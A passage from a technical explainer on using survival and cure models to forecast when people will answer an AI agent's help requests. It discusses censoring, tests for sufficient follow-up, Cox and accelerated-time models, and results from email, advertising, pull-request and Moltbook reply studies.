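To get the chance of an answer in the next s minutes, the agent multiplies this by 1 − Sᵤ(t + s)/Sᵤ(t), the chance that an answer arrives in that time if one is coming. The table uses p = 0.3 and a constant answer rate with a mean wait of 15 minutes for the rest.

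| Minutes of silence | Still pending | Chance that an answer ever comes | Chance of an answer in the next 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| 10 | 66% | 55% | 40% |
| 30 | 39% | 24% | 18% |
| 60 | 31% | 4% | 3% |

The odds of an eventual answer start at 7 to 3 in favour, and every 15 minutes of silence divides them by e, about 2.7. The forecast falls because silence makes it more likely that this request is one nobody will answer, not because anyone's habits change during the wait.

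The agent again fits the model using the likelihood. An answer at minute y contributes (1 − p) · fᵤ(y), where fᵤ is the density of response times among requests that do get answers, and a timeout at minute y contributes p + (1 − p) · Sᵤ(y). The first term of the timeout's contribution covers the possibility that the request would never be answered, and the second covers the possibility that it would be answered later. Papastamoulis and Milienos (2024), in *bayesCureRateModel*, list more than a dozen software packages for such models and mention uses including divorce, reoffending and loan default.

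### Why a short record can't tell never from late

Suppose the agent always gives up after ten minutes. In one office, the model in the table is correct, and 30% of requests are never answered. In a second office, every request is eventually answered, at a constant rate with a mean wait of 24 minutes. During the first ten minutes, the shares of requests still unanswered in the two offices differ by at most about one percentage point. After an hour, 31% are unanswered in the first office and 8% in the second.

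With a very long log, the agent could detect the small difference in the first ten minutes, but only if it already knew that response times followed one of these two shapes. Without that assumption, no amount of data would help, because the log contains nothing beyond the agent's longest timeout. Patilea and Van Keilegom (2017), in *A General Approach for Cure Models in Survival Analysis*, deal with this limit by assuming that anyone still waiting at the latest time an event could appear in the data will wait forever. The estimated share of requests that are never answered is then the height at which the curve ends.

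The twelve-request log, with its original five timeouts, includes a few longer waits but still provides little information about the share of requests that are never answered. A mixture model with a constant response rate for requests that are eventually answered fits best when that share is about 15%, but any share from zero to about 55% is compatible with the data by the usual 95% likelihood criterion. The assumed share has little effect on some forecasts but largely determines others.

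| Assumed share never answered | Best-fitting mean for the rest | Chance of an answer in the next 20 minutes, after 10 minutes | The same, after 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31 minutes | 47% | 47% |
| 15% | 22 minutes | 46% | 16% |
| 50% | 16 minutes | 25% | 2% |

More medical data do not always settle the matter quickly either. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of six cancer trials, each analysed at an earlier and a later date. The early cure-model estimates of average survival sometimes differed meaningfully from the later ones, in unpredictable directions.

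### What a flat end of the curve shows

A long flat stretch at the end of the Kaplan–Meier curve, with many requests still under observation, is evidence that answers have become rare over that stretch, but not that they have stopped for good.

Putter and Andersen demonstrate this with simulated data. They drew 5,000 event times from a distribution in which everyone eventually has the event, so the true "cured" share is zero. The event rate rises and falls in a regular wave and periodically comes close to zero. When observation ended during the first lull, the curves for both halves of the sample flattened between 55% and 60%. These plateaus passed the standard tests for a genuine plateau, and a fitted cure model estimated the cured share at 56% and 54%. When observation instead ended during the next lull, the same data gave a plateau of about 25%, which also passed the tests.

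Office hours produce a curve very like this one, although its shape looks contrived, as Putter and Andersen admit. If an agent sends requests in the late afternoon and stops listening at midnight, the share still unanswered will fall until people go home and then stay flat for hours. The flat stretch reflects the time of day, and some of the requests recorded as "never answered" would get a reply at nine the next morning.

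A change in how closely the agent watches can also distort the end of the curve. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a transplant study of 48 patients with a year of active monitoring, followed by up to seven months in which doctors recorded only the events they happened to hear about. The full data gave little support for a cure model, but the same checks supported one when the data were cut off at one year. An agent that monitors a channel live for an hour and then checks its inbox only occasionally should likewise test whether its conclusions change when it cuts the data off at one hour.

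### Tests for sufficient follow-up

Maller and Zhou developed the standard tests for sufficient follow-up in the 1990s. They consider follow-up sufficient if the longest possible observation period is at least as long as the longest time an eventual answer can take. Otherwise, the end of the curve overestimates the share of requests that never get an answer.

The test compares the longest wait in the log with the latest answer. If answers were still arriving when observation stopped, a large log would almost certainly contain one close to the end, so a wide gap suggests that they had stopped. To judge whether the gap is wide, the test takes a window of the same length just before the latest answer and counts the N answers in it, including the latest. If answers were still arriving as often as in that window, the chance that none of n requests got an answer during the gap would be about

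α = (1 − N/n)ⁿ

Under the test, follow-up counts as sufficient when α is below 0.05. In the twelve-request log, the longest wait is 60 minutes and the latest answer came at minute 45. The window from minute 30 to minute 45 contains one answer, so α = (11/12)¹² = 0.35, and the agent can't conclude that its follow-up is sufficient.

Three answers in the window are enough for a large log to pass the test, which is too lenient. Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, review evidence that the test passes data sets with insufficient follow-up more often than its nominal 5%. They also cite the criticism that its result can reverse as follow-up gets longer. A newer version requires at least ten answers in the window, but simulations suggest that even this passes too many data sets.

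Mudunkotuwa and colleagues apply the newer version of the test to 261 patients in a leukaemia trial. The longest observation was 7.28 years, the last event came at 4.60 years, and the curve ended at 33%. Nineteen events fell in the window, so the follow-up passed the test. But the events included death from any cause, and everyone eventually dies. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues accept this and interpret the "cured" as patients whose risk has become negligible for the period of interest. An agent should likewise take a passed test as support only for the claim that answers have become very rare by now.

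Yuen and Musta build that reading into the condition by calling follow-up practically sufficient when no more than a small share, such as 1%, of the eventual events would come after it ends. In the example with p = 0.3 and a mean of 15 minutes, the agent would have to watch for 69 minutes. Their test assumes that events only become less frequent after some point. An agent whose requests run overnight can't assume this, because replies may slow down and then pick up again.

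The tests also differ in their default assumption. In those of Maller and Zhou and of Yuen and Musta, follow-up is assumed to be too short unless the data show otherwise, while in a test by Xie and colleagues it is assumed to be long enough. Yuen and Musta consider the first approach safer when there is real doubt, because wrongly assuming that follow-up was long enough leads to wrong conclusions about the share of cases in which the event never happens. An agent that made this mistake would give up on people who were about to answer.

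*Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates* (2025) notes that follow-up can be long enough for a log as a whole but too short for a particular group. If the agent waits a full day for quick colleagues but only ten minutes for a slow one, it can't use the long waits to judge whether the slow colleague will ever answer.

The agent often doesn't need to know whether an unanswered request would ever be answered. Putter and Andersen argue that researchers should estimate what happens over the period they observed, instead of the value of a curve at infinity. An agent with a deadline in two hours needs the chance of an answer within two hours, which is the same whether the remaining people would answer tomorrow or never. It needs to estimate the chance of never getting an answer only when a request has no deadline. Even then, the chance of no answer within a week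 is usually enough, and the agent can observe whether an answer arrives in that time by keeping the channel open for a week.

### Purchases that follow an advertisement

Online advertisers have long had to estimate what fraction of people who click on an advertisement go on to buy something, even though the purchase can come up to a month later. If someone clicked this morning and has not bought anything, the advertiser cannot yet tell whether that person will never buy or is still deciding.

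Suppose 10% of clicks eventually lead to a purchase, with exponentially distributed delays averaging two days. If clicks arrive evenly through a campaign's first day, only 2.1% of them will have led to a purchase by the end of that day. An advertiser who counted the rest as failures would underestimate the purchase rate almost fivefold. An agent makes the same mistake if it counts its newest pending requests as never answered.

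Chapelle's model, published in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), deals with this by modeling both whether a purchase will come and how long it will take. *Display advertising* (2017) describes it as a mixture model, fitted by maximum likelihood, in which the observed status of a click depends on the distribution of delays. The mixture model for help requests has the same structure. In the invented campaign, a click that has not led to a purchase after a day still has a 6% chance of doing so, and after a week the chance is 0.3%. The advertiser can learn from recent clicks without waiting a month to label them.

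The advertiser's delays are easier to handle than the agent's in one way, because a click is censored only because it is recent, which normally has nothing to do with how quickly the customer decides. Requests still open when the agent fits its model are censored for the same reason, but most of the agent's censoring comes from timeouts it chose.

### Replies among AI agents

*Fast Response or Silence* applies the same separation to Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents can post. People who receive a help request may behave quite differently from these agents, so the figures are not a suitable starting point for forecasting human answers. They do show how much the two parts of the model can differ.

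The data cover the network's first week, from 28 January to 4 February 2026, and 223,316 comments that could have received a direct reply. Within five minutes, 9.42% had one, and within an hour, 9.82%. Among the comments that got a reply, half had it within 4.55 seconds and 98% within five minutes. After five minutes of silence, then, the chance of a reply in the next 55 minutes was only about 0.4%:

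1 − (1 − 0.0982)/(1 − 0.0942) = 0.0044

The paper also finds that speeding up replies would have helped little. If every reply that eventually came had arrived within five minutes, the share of comments with a reply by then would have risen by only 0.19 percentage points. Almost all the comments still unanswered at five minutes never got a reply. The cause is uncertain, because the way the site ranks comments or schedules its agents could produce the same pattern as agents that fail to return to a conversation.

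The share of comments that received a reply at any time during the week was 9.60%, lower than the 9.82% that received one within an hour. The true probability of ever getting a reply can't be lower than the probability of getting one within an hour. The weekly figure is too low because it counts comments from the last minutes of the data as unanswered. The hourly figure is slightly too high because it leaves out comments observed for less than an hour, unless they already had a reply. A Kaplan–Meier estimate would avoid both errors. They are small here because replies came quickly, but they would be much larger in a log of people who take an hour to answer.

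Fitting a smooth curve caused a bigger problem. A model with an exponentially decaying reply rate predicted that 9.91% of comments would get a reply, close to the observed 9.60%, but it predicted a median reply time of 40 seconds instead of 4.55 seconds. An agent that checked only the total share of answers would have missed the timing error.

Reply rates and times on Moltbook also varied widely by topic. In social and casual forums, 10.95% of comments got a reply, with a median reply time of 4.5 seconds. In forums on building and programming, 1.72% did, with a median of 104 seconds. On Reddit, which the paper uses as a human baseline, 36% of comments in six technical forums got a reply within the few days the data covered, and replies typically took far longer than on Moltbook. A comment in those Reddit forums that had no reply after five minutes still had a real chance of getting one, so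 a pattern of early replies followed by almost none would describe them poorly.

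## Using the time of day, the responder and the urgency

An agent that asked the manager for approval at 16:50 on a Friday can use the recorded hour, responder and urgency as covariates in its forecast. The most direct way is to estimate a separate Kaplan–Meier curve for each combination, which needs no assumption about how the covariates interact.

There is too little data to fit a separate curve for every combination of conditions. Five parts of the day, weekdays and weekends, ten responders and two levels of urgency make 200 combinations, so a log of 1,000 requests has an average of five for each. In the earlier calculation, forecasting the period from minute 10 to minute 30 to within about ten percentage points took roughly 220 requests, so 200 separate curves would need 44,000, or six years' worth at twenty a day. Separate curves also share no information, so the manager's quick answers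 on Monday mornings would not affect the forecast for Monday afternoons.

### Widening the comparison group

Microsoft Research developed an early solution, an email system called PRIORITIES, which the company began using internally in 1998. It estimated how urgent each message was and forwarded urgent ones to a mobile device when the user was away. *Coordinate* (Horvitz, Koch and colleagues, 2002) describes a later version that forecast when the user would be back. It logged keyboard and mouse activity, nearby conversation, the time and the user's calendar. It then looked up past absences that had begun in similar circumstances and lasted at least as long as the present one, and counted how many ended within the next t minutes. The conditional chance of an answer can be calculated the same way, by counting answers instead of returns.

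The system divided the day into morning, lunchtime, afternoon, evening and night. One user's chance of returning within the next 15 minutes differed between these periods, even when the user had been away for the same length of time. In another example, the system estimated a 90% chance that a user who had stepped out for several minutes in the afternoon would return within six minutes.

Horvitz and colleagues found that a few weeks of logging usually supplied enough cases. When it didn't, their system widened the comparison group by dropping details of the hour, weekday and calendar in a fixed order. An agent could do the same. If only three past requests match "manager, Friday, late afternoon, urgent", it could drop the weekday first and the urgency next. The order matters because dropping the hour early would mix late afternoons with nights. The forecast can also jump without good reason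 when a single new request changes the comparison group. If the agent requires thirty cases, for example, the thirtieth Friday request switches it from the wide group to the narrow one.

COORDINATE, the successor to PRIORITIES, used data from several devices per person and replaced the widening with a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the recorded facts depend on one another. It learned a network for each query from the relevant past cases. It could also forecast when a user would return and stay for a while. For example, at 10:15 on a weekday with no meetings, it predicted that someone who had been away for 25 minutes would return within two and a quarter hours and stay for at least 15 minutes, at a confidence threshold of 80%.

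People skip some of the meetings in their calendars, so COORDINATE made one forecast for attending and one for not attending, and weighted each by its probability. Suppose the chance of a return within half an hour is 10% if the user attends the meeting and 80% if not. With a 64% chance of attendance, the forecast is 0.64 × 10% + 0.36 × 80% ≈ 35%.

The 64% is the share of 659 appointments over six months that one user attended. A model trained on the first 559 correctly predicted attendance for 92 of the last 100. It also matched the user's rating of interruptibility (low, medium or high) for 81 of them, whereas labelling every appointment "low" would have matched the user's rating for half of the full set. These results are for one person's meetings. A person at the desk may still ignore a request, so an agent would use presence as a covariate and estimate from its own log how much presence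 helps.

### One row for each request and interval

Regression lets the agent use every request to estimate the effect of every circumstance. The simplest version divides the wait into intervals and models whether an answer came in each one.

First, the agent gives each request one row for every interval that it watched. Each row records the interval, the circumstances, and a 1 if the answer came in that interval or a 0 if it didn't. A request gets no more rows after an answer or a timeout. With intervals of 0–10, 10–30 and 30–60 minutes, the request in the twelve-request log that was answered at minute 45 has three rows, marked 0, 0 and 1. A request that timed out at minute 10 has one row, marked 0. The twelve requests produce 19 rows in total.

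| Interval (minutes) | Rows | Rows with an answer | Chance of an answer | Unanswered at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 12 | 4 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 10–30 | 5 | 2 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 30–60 | 2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.200 |

The last column is the running product of one minus the chance of an answer in each interval, and it matches the Kaplan–Meier curve at minutes 10, 30 and 60.

Next, the agent fits a logistic regression to the rows. If p is the chance of an answer in interval k, the model is

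ln[p/(1 − p)] = αₖ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each interval has its own αₖ, so the answer rate can rise or fall freely with waiting time. Each x is a covariate, such as urgency, coded 1 for an urgent request and 0 for a routine one. Raising x by one multiplies the odds of an answer by e^β. If a routine request has a 10% chance of an answer in some five-minute interval, the odds are 1 to 9. If urgency triples the odds, they become 3 to 9, which is a 25% chance.

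With twelve intervals, the 200 combinations now need 27 numbers instead of 200 curves: twelve for the intervals, four for the parts of the day, one for the weekend, nine for the responders and one for urgency. This reduction relies on the assumption that urgency multiplies the odds by the same factor for everyone at every hour. If the agent has enough data, it can relax the assumption for a pair of covariates by adding their product as another x.

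To forecast, the agent multiplies again. Suppose the payment request has been pending for ten minutes and the model gives chances of 12%, 11%, 10% and 9% for the next four five-minute intervals. The chance of an answer by minute 30 is

1 − 0.88 × 0.89 × 0.90 × 0.91 = 36%

A request can supply several rows without being double counted, because the probabilities for its rows multiply to give the probability of its outcome. A request answered in its third interval, for example, contributes (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)p₃ to the likelihood. Timeouts in the middle of an interval can bias the estimates. People look slower than they are if the agent records a 0 for an interval it watched only in part, and faster if it drops such rows but keeps those where an answer came before the planned timeout. Short intervals that end at the usual timeouts avoid most of this bias.

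Some recent models use rows that look similar but record whether the answer has come by a given time. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (2026), for example, pairs each person's features with a series of time points. The expanded table soon becomes large, and the paper had to sample rows at random for a model that accepts only 8,192. A log of 2,000 requests with twelve time points would produce up to 24,000 rows.

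Alberge, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *SurvICL*, point out that such a model can predict a survival curve that rises, which is impossible, so users have to correct it afterwards. The layout as they describe it also biases the estimate, because an answered request gets a row for every time point, but a timed-out request gets rows only up to its timeout. At minute 20 of the twelve-request log, six of the nine remaining rows are marked "answered", or 67%, while the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 60%. Using one row per interval avoids this bias.

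### Multiplying the rate or stretching the time

Cox's proportional-hazards model, from 1972, does without intervals. It multiplies a baseline answer rate h₀(t), which can have any shape, by a factor that depends on the covariates:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) · exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

If r is the value of the exponential, the survival curve is the baseline curve raised to the power r, S(t | x) = S₀(t)^r. With very short intervals, the logistic model gives nearly the same results, because odds and probabilities are almost equal when both are small.

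The agent can estimate β without knowing the baseline. For each answer, it calculates how likely that request was to be the one answered, out of all those pending. Suppose five requests are pending at minute 15, two urgent and three routine, and urgency triples the rate. The chance that the answer goes to a particular urgent request is 3/(3 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1), or one third. The estimate in Cox's method is the β that maximizes the product of these chances over all the answers. Timed-out requests appear only in the denominators, and only until the agent stopped watching them.

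In accelerated failure-time models, the covariates instead multiply the waiting time by a factor c. If urgent requests take half as long as routine ones, the share of urgent requests still unanswered at minute 10 equals the share of routine ones still unanswered at minute 20. In general, S(t | x) = S₀(t/c).

"Twice as fast" therefore means different things in the two models. The next table applies both to the Kaplan–Meier curve from the twelve-request log.

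| | Baseline | Rate doubled (Cox) | Times halved (accelerated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswered at minute 10 | 67% | 44% | 40% |
| Unanswered at minute 30 | 40% | 16% | 20% |
| Chance of an answer between minutes 10 and 30 | 40% | 64% | 50% |

The Cox model and the accelerated model differ most about requests that nobody will ever answer. If the baseline curve levels off with 30% of requests unanswered, doubling the rate in the Cox model lowers that share to 0.3², or 9%. Halving the times in the accelerated model leaves it at 30%, because a request that would never be answered still goes unanswered. If urgency only makes willing people answer sooner, the accelerated model is closer to the truth. If it also gets answers from people who would otherwise have ignored the request, the Cox model may be closer.

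Accelerated models usually need an assumed shape for the baseline curve, and the obvious choice can be wrong. *Continuous Time Bayesian Networks for Inferring Users’ Presence and Activities* (Nodelman and Horvitz, 2003) extended the COORDINATE work by modelling how long users kept an application in the foreground. The durations peaked a little after the start and had long tails, so their mean was much greater than the most common value. A constant rate would not produce that peak. Of the four models compared, a distribution made of two successive constant-rate stages did best, and one with three stages did worst. Nodelman and Horvitz warn that this ranking may be misleading, because they did not fit the models to minimise the loss used to compare them. Two stages would also make sense for help requests, since a person has to notice the request and then deal with it, but a two-stage model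 alone cannot represent an answer rate that falls over time.

### Checking that the ratio stays constant

The Cox model assumes that the ratio between two requests' answer rates stays the same throughout the wait. The quickest way to check this is to count answers per waiting minute separately for the early and late parts of the wait. Here is an invented log with 38 answers.

| | Urgent | Routine | Ratio of rates |
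|---|---|---|---|
| First ten minutes | 12 answers in 200 minutes | 10 answers in 500 minutes | 3 |
| After ten minutes | 4 answers in 200 minutes | 12 answers in 600 minutes | 1 |

A single ratio for the whole wait would be about 2, which is too low at first and too high later. Plotting ln(−ln Ŝ) for the two groups also shows whether the ratio changes, since the two lines stay the same distance apart if it is constant.

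For models with several covariates, the standard check uses Schoenfeld residuals. Each time a request is answered, the agent takes its covariate value and subtracts the model's expected value, which is the average over the risk set weighted by answer rates. With the two urgent and three routine requests above, the model's probability that the next answer goes to an urgent one is 6/9, or 0.67. If it does, the residual is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33, and otherwise it is −0.67. Residuals that drift downwards as the wait gets longer show that the advantage of urgency is fading. Sinha, Vinay and Singh (2018), in *Modeling Time to Open of Emails with a Latent State*, applied this check to data on when people open marketing emails and found no such trend for the features they plotted, with p-values above 0.05.

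Finding no trend in a small log is only weak evidence that the ratio is constant. In the invented log, the ratio falls from 3 to 1, but the 95% interval for the later ratio runs from about 0.3 to 3, and a test for a difference between the two ratios gives a p-value of about 0.13. If the agent has enough data to detect a real change, it can give urgency separate coefficients for early and late intervals, or a separate baseline curve.

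### The hour moves on while a request waits

Urgency and responder usually stay fixed during a wait, but the time of day doesn't. Suppose the agent sends a request at 16:30. The answer rate is 0.03 per minute until people leave at 17:00 and 0.0005 per minute overnight. The chance of an answer by 17:00 is

1 − exp(−30 × 0.03) = 59%

If no answer has come by 17:00, the chance of one in the next hour is 1 − exp(−60 × 0.0005) = 3%, compared with 83% for an hour of working time. An agent that recorded only "sent in the afternoon" and kept using the afternoon rate would expect an answer by 18:00 and almost certainly not get one. The chance of an answer rises to 38% by 9:00 the next morning and to 75% by 9:30, after half an hour of working time.

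The row layout handles this by giving each row the clock time of its own interval. For a request sent at 16:30, the third 15-minute row records both "30–45 minutes waited" and "17:00–17:15". The model can then separate the effect of a long wait from the effect of the evening, as long as the log has requests sent at different hours. If the agent sends every request at 16:30, waiting time and clock time rise together and their effects can't be separated. Clock time should be in the responder's time zone, because the same UTC hour can be morning for one colleague and midnight for another.

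The agent can look up what time it will be in an hour, but it can't look up whether the responder will be at their desk. Suppose the status has just changed to "away". People answer at 0.05 per minute when present and 0.002 when away, and those who are away come back at a rate of 0.03 per minute. If the agent assumes that the person stays away, the chance of an answer within an hour is 11%. Allowing for their return (and assuming that they then stay), the chance of no answer is

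e^(−0.032 × 60) + 0.03/(0.05 − 0.032) × (e^(−0.032 × 60) − e^(−0.05 × 60)) = 0.31

so the chance of an answer is 69%. The first term covers people who stay away all hour without answering, and the second covers those who return but haven't answered yet. For this calculation, the agent needs a forecast of presence like COORDINATE's. A simpler alternative is to collect past requests that were pending when a status changed to "away" and count how many got an answer in the following hour. The returns are then already in the data.

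### Learning about each responder from little data

People differ a lot in how fast they answer, but most of them will have few requests in the log. If the agent has waited a total of 30 minutes for a new colleague without an answer, an estimate based only on that colleague's record puts their rate of answering at zero, which would mean they never answer. Using only the group's average ignores what the agent knows about people it asks often. Partial pooling combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the individual's record as it grows.

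For constant answer rates, the arithmetic is simple. The agent describes the spread of rates across people with a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1)·e^(−bλ). A person who gave d answers in E waiting minutes contributes λ^d·e^(−λE) to the likelihood. The product of the two is another gamma distribution, with a + d in place of a and b + E in place of b, so the estimated rate is

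(a + d)/(b + E)

The prior therefore has the same effect as *a* answers in *b* minutes of waiting that the agent saw before meeting this person. With a prior of 2 answers in 60 minutes and a record of 1 answer in 200 minutes, the estimate is 3/260, or 1.2% per minute. That is between the 0.5% from the person's record alone and the 3.3% from the prior alone. For the new colleague with no answers in 30 minutes, the estimate is 2/90, or 2.2% per minute.

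The agent can choose a and b from the whole group's records. Each responder contributes a factor of

bᵃ · Γ(a + d) / [Γ(a) · (b + E)^(a+d)]

where Γ is the gamma function, and the agent looks for the a and b that make the product over all responders largest. If people are much alike, b comes out large and the estimates stay close to the average. If they vary widely, b is small and each person's own record soon dominates. With only three or four responders, the group says little about its own spread, so the choice remains partly a guess.

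A forecast should also allow for the remaining uncertainty about the rate. The chance of an answer within the next s minutes is

1 − [(b + E)/(b + E + s)]^(a+d)

For someone the agent has never asked, the chance of an answer within twenty minutes is 1 − (60/80)² = 44%. After ten minutes of silence, those ten minutes are added to E, and the chance of an answer in the next twenty minutes falls to 1 − (70/90)² = 40%.

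One answer in 200 minutes of waiting suggests a slower-than-average responder if the wait fell during working hours, but a faster-than-average one if it fell at night. To adjust for this, the agent replaces waiting minutes with the number of answers an average colleague would have given over the same minutes, and estimates a personal multiplier on that average rate. With the rates from the 16:30 example, 200 working minutes correspond to 6 expected answers and 200 night minutes to 0.1. Using a prior worth 2 expected answers, the multiplier is (2 + 1)/(2 + 6) = 0.4 for the working minutes and (2 + 1)/(2 + 0.1) = 1.4 for the night minutes.

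Monod, Micheli and Bhatt (2025), in *NeuralSurv*, also put a gamma prior on the overall scale of the event rate, and let a neural network adjust the rate for each case. They report better-calibrated forecasts than other neural survival models when data are scarce. Their prior covers the whole data set, so an agent would still have to add something for individual responders.

### Fast and slow responders in one curve

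Pooling people who answer at different rates also changes the shape of the curve. Suppose the agent sends half its requests to a colleague who answers at a constant rate of 6% per minute and half to one who answers at a constant 0.6%.

| Minutes of silence | Pending requests that went to the slow colleague | Pooled answer rate per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 63% | 2.6% |
| 30 | 83% | 1.5% |
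| 60 | 96% | 0.8% |

The pooled rate falls by three quarters within an hour because the fast colleague's requests leave the risk set first. After ten minutes of silence, the pooled forecast of an answer in the next twenty minutes is 33%. The correct figures are 70% for the fast colleague and 11% for the slow one. The pooled forecast is right only if the agent doesn't know who received the request, as with a shared inbox, where silence is also evidence about who has it.

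Knowing the responder's name may not remove the whole decline, because the same person is sometimes at the desk and sometimes away.

Leaving out the responder can also make another covariate fail the test for a constant ratio. Suppose urgency doubles everyone's answer rate, and rates vary across people according to the gamma prior above. The pooled rate after t minutes is 2/(60 + t) for routine requests and 4/(60 + 2t) for urgent ones. Their ratio starts at 2 and falls to 1.33 after an hour, even though urgency doubles each person's rate throughout the wait. The agent should add the responder to the model and test again before concluding that the effect of urgency fades during a wait.

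### What an urgent label predicts and what it changes

Marking a request urgent may not speed up the answer, even if the log shows that people answer urgent requests sooner, because the agent may send more of them at times when people answer quickly. Suppose the agent has sent 200 requests during office hours, 160 of them marked urgent, and 200 in the evening, 40 of them marked urgent. People ignore the label and answer 60% of the office-hours requests within half an hour, but only 10% of the evening ones.

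| | Sent in office hours | Sent in the evening | Answered within half an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked urgent | 160 | 40 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Routine | 40 | 160 | 40 of 200 (20%) |

The urgent label predicts well whether a human will answer, but doesn't affect it. The agent can use the label for forecasting as long as it keeps labelling requests in the same way. If it starts marking its evening requests urgent, about 10% of them will still get an answer within half an hour, far below the forecast of 50%.

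Adding the hour to the model solves the problem in this example, but the agent may also mark requests urgent for reasons that aren't in the log, such as that the person said they were expecting the request or that the question is short. If urgent requests also have shorter timeouts, the model has to include urgency anyway to keep the timeouts from biasing the curve.

*Nudge* (Maddila, Upadrasta and colleagues, 2020) used random assignment to measure the effect of reminders about overdue pull requests, which are proposed code changes waiting for review. Over nine months in 147 code repositories at Microsoft, the system found 12,356 pull requests that were taking longer than predicted and sent reminders for a randomly chosen 8,500. The reminders reduced the average lifetime of a pull request by about 60%. (The paper gives the reminded share as 55%, but 8,500 of 12,356 is 69%, so the exact numbers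 are somewhat uncertain.) The study measured the time until the pull request closed, so an agent can't infer from it how much sooner a reminder would bring a first answer.

Maddila and colleagues later extended the system to 8,000 repositories, where 84% of the pull requests with a reminder closed within a week. This time every overdue pull request got a reminder, so there was no group without reminders to compare that figure with. An agent that always marks important requests urgent also lacks a comparison group. To measure the label's effect, it would have to leave the label off some borderline requests, chosen at random.

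### Measured results on opening emails

Email data show how well such models work at scale, although opening an email is only the first step towards answering it. Sinha and colleagues, then at Adobe, tracked more than 70 million marketing emails for ten days each. Recipients opened about 8% of the emails in the training data, 43% of those within three hours and 74% within twelve.

For the main comparison, they set a single limit of 3, 6 or 12 hours in each version and censored every email still unopened at that limit. They compared a plain logistic regression, which predicts only whether the recipient opens the email within the limit, with Cox models and a mixture model. The mixture model uses a logistic regression to predict whether the recipient is someone who opens such emails at all, and a Cox model to predict how soon. They also tried predicting the time to opening with a linear regression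 that left out unopened emails.

The table gives the results on later emails. The ranking score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen opened email above an unopened one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The timing error is the average gap between predicted and actual opening time, divided by the actual time, for opened emails only.

| Limit | Ranking: logistic | Ranking: Cox | Ranking: mixture | Timing error: linear | Timing error: Cox | Timing error: mixture |
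|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 0.937 | 0.937 | 0.935 | 7.8 | 10.0 | 7.4 |
| 6 hours | 0.944 | 0.944 | 0.942 | 10.2 | 23.2 | 9.3 |
| 12 hours | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.951 | 13.4 | 29.1 | 11.7 |

Logistic regression ranks emails as well as the survival models do. This makes sense because every email has the same time limit, so the log records whether each one was opened in time. An agent with a single fixed deadline could also use a yes-or-no model if it gave every request in its log at least that long to be answered. It would need a survival model if its timeouts varied or it needed forecasts for several deadlines.

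The timing predictions are poor for every model. Even the best model's average error is seven times the actual opening time, though emails opened within a minute or two inflate this measure. Most of the predicted curves never fell to one half and so had no median, so the researchers used a much earlier point on the curve as the prediction.

The recipient's past open rate was the strongest single feature and accounted for most of the models' predictive power. On the first set of held-out emails, it scored between 0.86 and 0.88 by itself, compared with 0.93 to 0.95 for the full models.

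Singh, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *An RNN-Survival Model to Decide Email Send Times*, added the time of sending and used a recurrent neural network, which processes a person's past emails in order. They again censored unopened emails at 3, 6 or 12 hours. They measured performance with the C-index, the share of comparable pairs that a model puts in the right order. With a 12-hour limit and 16 past emails per person, the network scored 0.862 and a standard Cox model scored 0.843. With four past emails, the scores were 0.827 and 0.810. Singh and colleagues left out logistic regression because it can't predict a time, so the result doesn't show whether the network would rank emails better than logistic regression, which had tied for first place two years earlier.

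They then ranked the sending times for each of 30,000 customers. Customers opened 19.2% of emails that arrived in the best-ranked tenth of times and 7.0% in the worst-ranked tenth, which usually fell between midnight and five in the morning. The open rate was at least 15.3% in every other tenth, so for these emails the hour mattered mainly at night. The figures come from past campaigns in which the sender chose who got which email and when, so they don't measure the effect of moving an email from night to day.

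### Measured results on first responses to pull requests

Pull requests are closer to help requests, since someone has to respond. Khatoonabadi, Abdellatif and colleagues studied 20 large open-source projects in *Predicting the First Response Latency of Maintainers and Contributors in Pull Requests* (2023). For each project, they trained models to predict whether a maintainer (someone with authority over the code) would first respond within a day, within a week or later. Merging or closing the pull request counted as a response. CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, did best, with an average ranking score of 0.64 and a range of 0.58 to 0.72 across projects. Logistic regression averaged 0.62.

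These scores are far below those for emails. One likely reason is that the email models had data on the specific recipient and their habits, while any of a project's maintainers (about 200 in the median project) might respond first to a pull request. Khatoonabadi and colleagues represented all the maintainers by one number, the median time to first response over the last three months. That median covers only pull requests that got a response, so it is biased in the same way as an average over answered requests only. The researchers were surprised that this median was not among the five most useful features.

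The day of submission was among the five, with faster responses to pull requests submitted early in the week. The hour was not, perhaps because the data gave it in UTC for people all over the world. The models also used only the day and hour of submission and nothing that happened afterwards, which the researchers found to be the main cause of the errors. For example, if the automatic tests fail, maintainers usually wait for a correction before they look at the code. With one row per interval, a model could use the failed test as soon as it happens.

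The three classes don't cover a wait that is still going on. A pull request that has been open for three days without a response could end up in the second or third class, and one that never gets a response fits none of them, unless "later" also covers pull requests that are never answered. An agent that copied this design would have to discard the requests that timed out after ten minutes or guess their class.

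### Pretrained models for small logs

Most agents will have hundreds of requests rather than millions. Tabular foundation models may suit them because these models need no training on the user's own data. They are neural networks trained on a very large number of artificial tables. Given a new table, such as a log of requests and their circumstances, they predict the outcome for a new row. In June 2026, *Tabular Foundation Models for Clinical Survival Analysis via Survival-Aware Adaptation* still described their value for real clinical survival data as not well established.

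Alberge and colleagues trained their model, SurvICL, on artificial logs with censored times but scored its predictions against the true times, which they knew because they had generated them. The model could therefore learn from examples how to correct for censoring. They drew the artificial times from a proportional-odds model, in which a covariate multiplies the odds that the event has happened by time t. Under that model, differences in rates fade during the wait, much as they do when an agent pools fast and slow responders.

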